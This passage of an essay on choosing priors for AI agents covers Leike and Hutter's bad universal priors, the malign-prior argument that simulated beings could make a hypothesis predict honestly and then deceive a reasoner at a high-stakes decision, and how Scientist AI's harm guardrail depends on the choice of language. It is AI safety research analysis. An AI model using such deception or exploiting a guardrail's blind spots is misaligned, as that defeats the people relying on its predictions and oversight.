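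Suppose an agent can use an old device that works 30 percent of the time or a new one that works 90 percent of the time, and each success earns a reward of 1. The policy is "always use the old device", and ε is 0.1. The agent then gives odds of 10 to 1 that trying the new device will end all rewards. Even if it were sure that the new device would otherwise always work, it would expect an average reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, per run from switching, compared with about 0.3 from staying. It therefore never tries the new device and misses an average of 0.6 successes per run.

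The same prior does almost no harm when used only for prediction. It gives every record at least 0.05 times the probability that ξ gives it, so by the loss bound its total loss exceeds ξ's by at most 4.3 bits. While the agent follows the policy, its forecasts are identical to ξ's. The guarantee that makes Solomonoff's prior attractive for prediction therefore doesn't extend to an agent, whose actions determine what evidence it gets.

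Leike and Hutter show that a prior of this kind can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third bit right in a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, which is worse than guessing. AIXI has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. But they also show that under some universal priors, doing nothing scores almost as high.

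"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a universal prior that treats all actions alike. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and cares only about its first m steps. Every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step, and wherever a bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so the agent's choices don't affect the probability of anything it will observe in those steps. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and no observation during the m steps can change that. The agent can't learn which actions work, even though treating them symmetrically may look like an honest expression of ignorance.

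Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind these priors are unnatural, which suggests nobody would choose them, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One test is whether each machine can run the other's programs with a short interpreter, but a bad machine can pass it. With ε at 0.1, the bad machine needs at most 4 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. In the other direction, the interpreter only has to describe the original machine, the policy and ε, so it is short if these are simple. The test also requires somebody to choose a standard machine. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to sets of environments that do not contain the mixture ξ by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes departures from the policy and giving the copy much more weight.

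Forcing the agent to explore would break the trap. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible from wherever it ends up, whatever universal prior it starts with. But it has to take actions it considers very likely to be dangerous or lose reward, and it can meet this standard by getting permanently stuck in a situation with low rewards. The problem also disappears in one class of environments where every state remains reachable, provided the agent looks further and further ahead. No mistake is permanent there, so hell isn't among the hypotheses. But some real mistakes are permanent, so a prior that excludes them to get this guarantee lacks support for some real environments.

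These results show that coherence and support are not enough for an agent's prior. A builder has good reason to check what the prior implies about actions the agent hasn't tried, and to reject one that predicts disaster without evidence. Many priors would pass that test, so this is another argument that the choice of prior needs reasons, but it doesn't show that only one prior is correct.

### Could other beings manipulate the universal prior?

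The bad priors above need a peculiar reference machine. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that the universal prior might be dangerous even with an ordinary one. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a clear version of the argument:

1. The universal prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so a short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws.
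2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings with goals may evolve and gain control of their surroundings.
3. If they discover that a simple program describes their universe, they can infer that it is one of the hypotheses in somebody else's universal prior.
4. They could then simulate a reasoner who uses that prior and make part of their universe reproduce what the reasoner observes. A program that takes its output from that part would predict well and gain weight.
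5. When the reasoner faces an important decision, they could change the output to influence it.

The rival hypothesis is a program that simulates our own universe and picks out the data the reasoner sees. Xu thinks picking out one person's data from a universe would be very complicated. The beings have an advantage because they would already be aiming at reasoners with important decisions to make. He guesses that a universe containing such beings takes 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify, while the reasoner's own observations contain at least a million bytes. He also guesses that the beings gain a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits, by concentrating on the right reference machines and the important decisions. Nobody knows how to measure these quantities.

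Xu argues that a program needn't be longer to predict honestly and then deceive than to predict honestly throughout, because it needn't contain the deception. It contains only the laws of a universe, and the beings in that universe work out the strategy themselves. The loss bound also gives little protection. A hypothesis that matches the honest one for a million predictions and then assigns the actual outcome a probability of 1 percent instead of 99 loses only 6.6 bits relative to the honest one. Deception poses little danger to a reasoner who gets feedback on every decision and can recover from mistakes, because each deception reduces the hypothesis's weight. But the beings could save their deception for a decision that produces no feedback.

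In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic of Christiano's argument objects that the beings can't know which part of their universe the program reads. Nothing they observe depends on the rule for producing output, so they would be guessing among an enormous number of rules. Christiano replies that they can ignore rules whose output they can't affect and send the same signal through many channels at once, for example in the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter. He thinks a program is much more likely to read such a signal than the output of a particular camera on Earth. The two disagree about the relative weights of these output rules, which neither can calculate.

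In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist raised another difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computer program can't use it or simulate anyone who does. A commenter replied that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency, so understanding a reasoner well enough to influence it may take much less computing power than running it. This is true of many ordinary problems, but an uncomputable method is different. For a real machine, the important question is whether the malign prior argument applies to computable approximations. Limiting each program's running time would exclude long simulations of other universes, but it would usually also exclude a full simulation of our own.

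Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, explains why he came to take the idea more seriously. Solomonoff's theory places the reasoner outside the world it predicts, so the universal prior does not favour hypotheses on which the data reach a computer or a brain. The honest hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify where in the universe the data come from, while the beings would already be interested in places where decisions are made. Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. He guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice. David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the argument depends little on the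 universal prior and that a more general argument can replace it. If he is right, choosing another prior might not remove the problem.

This is much more speculative than Leike and Hutter's theorem. Its main lesson for a builder is that a prior whose support includes every computable hypothesis will include some she would never want her system to rely on. A good reason for using the prior as a whole doesn't make each of those hypotheses safe.

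### What the builders already know

The usual argument against an ignorance prior is that it throws information away. Suppose the operator has records of a thousand similar devices whose success rates roughly follow a Beta(9,1) distribution, with a mean of 0.9. He tries a new device and it fails once. A machine that ignores the records and starts from a uniform prior gives the next run a success probability of 1/3, well below his threshold of 75 percent. A machine that starts from Beta(9,1) gives it 9/11, or about 0.82, and would try again.

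Hutter would start from an objective prior and then condition it on everything known, including the records of the other devices. Jaynes likewise requires his robot to use all the relevant information it has. Only the starting prior then needs to express ignorance, and the machine would never make a decision from that prior alone. After updating on the thousand records, the machine should make much the same forecasts as one whose builder gave it a Beta(9,1) prior, provided its model lets it learn about one device from others.

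To condition on what she knows, the builder must express it as data with a likelihood. This is easy for a thousand records and hard for an engineer's sense that a supplier has become careless. Conditioning also doesn't correct every bad prior. Even the whole scientific record could leave Leike and Hutter's prior uncorrected if that prior predicts disaster only when *this agent* departs from its policy, because the record contains nothing about that. An objective prior is therefore a useful starting point if it is a good one, but a builder could do as well with an informed prior whose sources she has written down.

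A subjectivist may say that a default prior needs only wide support. This is nearly right for repeated forecasts, where a mixture of the builder's serious candidates would be a good default, although another builder might choose different weights. Wide support would not be enough for a decision made before the evidence arrives, or for an agent whose prior discourages it from collecting evidence.

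Appealing to simplicity does not restore a unique prior, because what counts as simple depends on the language. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) shows that, for a finite list of hypotheses, every prior that gives them all positive probability is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code. For example, if three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, we can give them codewords of 1, 2 and 4 bits. Their simplicity weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16, and each original probability is between one and two times its weight.

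### Arguing with a machine that expects the opposite

Yudkowsky holds that no argument can persuade a mind with no inductive bias, because an argument can work only through the ways a mind already responds to evidence. A mind with the wrong bias may be just as hard to persuade. For example, a machine that used the mirror image of Laplace's rule would, after a thousand successes in a row, give another success a probability of 1/1002. We could point out that its forecasts have nearly always been wrong, but if it applies the same rule to its own record, it will conclude that they are about to be right.

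Yudkowsky does not infer that all priors are equally good. He calls probability "subjectively objective", meaning that it exists only in minds but nobody can change it by wishing. Suppose a lottery has a hundred million tickets. Someone born with a prior that gives his own ticket a 90 percent chance would stand by that figure on reflection, just as other people stand by one in a hundred million. Each would judge the other's prior by his own and find it badly wrong. Yudkowsky finds this acceptable because nobody can judge a prior without using one. He is still confident that the chance really is one in a hundred million.

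Yudkowsky presents this as a reading of Jaynes, who recommended always writing P(A | I) instead of P(A), where I is the reasoner's information. But for Jaynes, I determines the probability, so two robots with the same information must agree. When Yudkowsky uses the notation for the lottery, the symbol after the bar includes the person's whole prior. The two people therefore condition on different things even if they have learned the same facts, and requiring reasoners with the same information to have the same prior can't settle their dispute.

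His position therefore doesn't support uniqueness, at least not from a standpoint that every possible mind would accept, but it fits the demand for reasons quite well. A builder already expects the future to resemble the past in many ways, and she can use those expectations to reject the mirror image of Laplace's rule for her machine. Her reasons only need to persuade people who share enough of her assumptions to assess them, as is true in engineering generally.

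### Using a set of priors

A builder who can't defend a single prior might give the machine many and have it report the range of their forecasts. The statistician Peter Walley developed a well-known model of this kind in the 1990s. For a success rate, his set contains every prior of the form Beta(st, s(1 − t)), where t can be any number between 0 and 1. The number t is the prior's forecast for the first run, and s is the number of runs the prior counts for, which is the same throughout the set. After n successes in N runs, each prior gives another success a probability of

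(n + st)/(N + s).

As t goes from 0 to 1, this rises from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s). With s = 2, three successes in three runs give a range from 3/5 to 5/5, or 0.6 to 1.

| Record | Lowest probability of success | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| No runs | 0 | 1 |
| 3 successes in 3 runs | 0.600 | 1 |
| 10 successes in 10 runs | 0.833 | 1 |
| 300 successes in 400 runs | 0.746 | 0.751 |

A set of priors represents ignorance better than a single prior does. Machine A gives an untested device a probability of 1/2, the same as it would give a coin known to be fair. Walley's model gives the coin exactly 1/2 and the device anything from 0 to 1. But someone still has to choose s, so the model does not remove the choice of prior. Machine B's forecast of 0.57 after three successes is outside the range for s = 2, because its prior counts for twenty runs rather than two. If the builder puts no upper limit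 on s, the range after three successes goes back to 0 to 1, so the machine learns nothing from them.

The first drawback of using a set of priors is indecision. After three successes, some priors in the set put the device's chance of success above the operator's threshold of 75 percent and others put it below. One common rule is to judge each action by its worst expected result across the set. The lowest probability is 0.6, at which the operator expects to lose $0.60 with $1 to gain and $3 to lose, so he would wait until he had seen six successes in a row. But if he has to run the device himself to get evidence, he never starts, because with no runs the worst case is an expected loss of almost $3. This is the same trap as in Leike and Hutter's construction, although here it comes from caution.

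Another cost is that evidence can make a set of priors less precise, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose the machine knows nothing about the device, and someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. The probability of heads is exactly 1/2. A reliable observer then reports that either the coin landed heads and the device worked, or it landed tails and the device failed. If x is the probability that the device works, the probability of heads becomes

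(½x) / (½x + ½(1 − x)) = x,

and x could be anything from 0 to 1. The opposite report would have had the same effect. The machine knows in advance that its precise opinion about the coin will disappear whatever it hears, so it might even pay not to listen.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, builds a theory of learning agents on sets like these. It is meant for a world too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe completely, partly because the world contains the agent. A hypothesis can be a set of distributions, such as all those in which the device succeeds on every second run, with the other runs left open. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. A worst-case reasoner who updates each prior separately may later abandon a plan that looked best at the start. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by also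 tracking how well the plan would have done if events had gone differently. However, the agent still needs weights for its hypotheses, so the problem of choosing a prior remains at that level, and the worst-case rule may make it too cautious.

In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter suggested that the universal prior already contains a set of probability distributions. Its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, and many people interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. They argued that it is equally natural to interpret it as complete ignorance about what comes next. The prior then represents every way of distributing the missing probability, and they calculate an action's value with a Choquet integral, a kind of average that in this case gives the expected value under the worst of those distributions.

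Reading the missing probability as death rather than ignorance can change a decision. Suppose the device succeeds with probability 0.70, which earns the operator $1, and fails with probability 0.15, which loses him $3. The remaining 0.15 is missing. If it represents death, and death counts as neither a gain nor a loss, he expects to gain 0.70 × $1 − 0.15 × $3 = $0.25 by running the device. If it represents ignorance, the worst case adds it to failure, and he expects to lose $0.20. For AIXI's usual rewards, which are never below 0, the two readings give the same result because nothing is worse than getting no reward. Wyeth and Hutter's proposal handles ignorance about the missing part, but it doesn't resolve the choice of reference machine.

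### The prior in Scientist AI

Some AI researchers have to choose a prior in practice because they have proposed systems whose safety depends on Bayesian reasoning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model proposes causal theories to explain the data, and its inference machine answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. One intended use is as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the probability of harm is above a threshold.

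The main safety advantage comes from averaging over theories. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, a system that commits to a single theory may overlook the danger, while one that averages will report a substantial risk. The prior over theories follows Solomonoff's, halving with each extra bit of a theory's length in some chosen language. It has wide support because theories can be any length. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and say it remains open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough about the choice of theories.

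The choice of language can affect whether the guardrail blocks an action. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1 percent chance of causing harm, and two theories fit the data equally well. Under one theory, an action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, and under the other it has a 90 percent chance.

| Length of the theory that predicts harm, compared with the other | Probability of harm | Guardrail |
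|---|---|---|
| 3 bits shorter | 80% | blocks |
| Same length | 45% | blocks |
| 3 bits longer | 10% | blocks |
| 10 bits longer | 0.2% | allows |

Ten bits is little more than one character of ordinary computer text, and two reasonable languages could easily differ by that much. More data would usually decide between the theories, but a guardrail has to work before anyone has tried the dangerous action.

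In the 2025 design, a neural network would learn to approximate the posterior, so the network's bias towards some functions would also affect the answers. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields. They also expect the prior to favour honest theories over those with hidden agendas. If they expect this only because of the theories' length, Xu's answer applies, because a short theory can lead to deceptive behaviour without describing it.

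Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the role of the prior clearer in a later version of the design, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They start with a prior P₀ over the truth of statements in ordinary language and condition it on a dataset. Most text in the dataset is recorded as a claim somebody made, not as a fact, so the system has to explain why people say things instead of imitating them. Training never rewards the system for the effects of its predictions. Under their assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training favors this.

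Bengio and colleagues state that this guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the truth. An honest system can still be wrong if it has a bad prior or too little data, and their theorem does not cover harm from honest mistakes. This is a serious gap for a guardrail. If P₀ gives too little weight to some hazard, the ideal predictor will underestimate it, and so will the theorem's measure of danger, which uses the same posterior. A guardrail that blocks every unfamiliar action has the opposite problem, since it prevents anyone from collecting the evidence that would show which actions are safe.

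The builder of such a system could calculate the probability of harm in several languages and look at the range, as Walley does for success rates. In the example above, the range would be 0.2 to 80 percent. She could then block the action until someone finds a safe way to test which theory is right. This would make the guardrail slower and more cautious, and she would still have to decide which languages to include. But if she used only the language in which the dangerous theory is ten bits longer, she would see a risk of 0.2 percent and have no sign that the figure depended on her choice of language.
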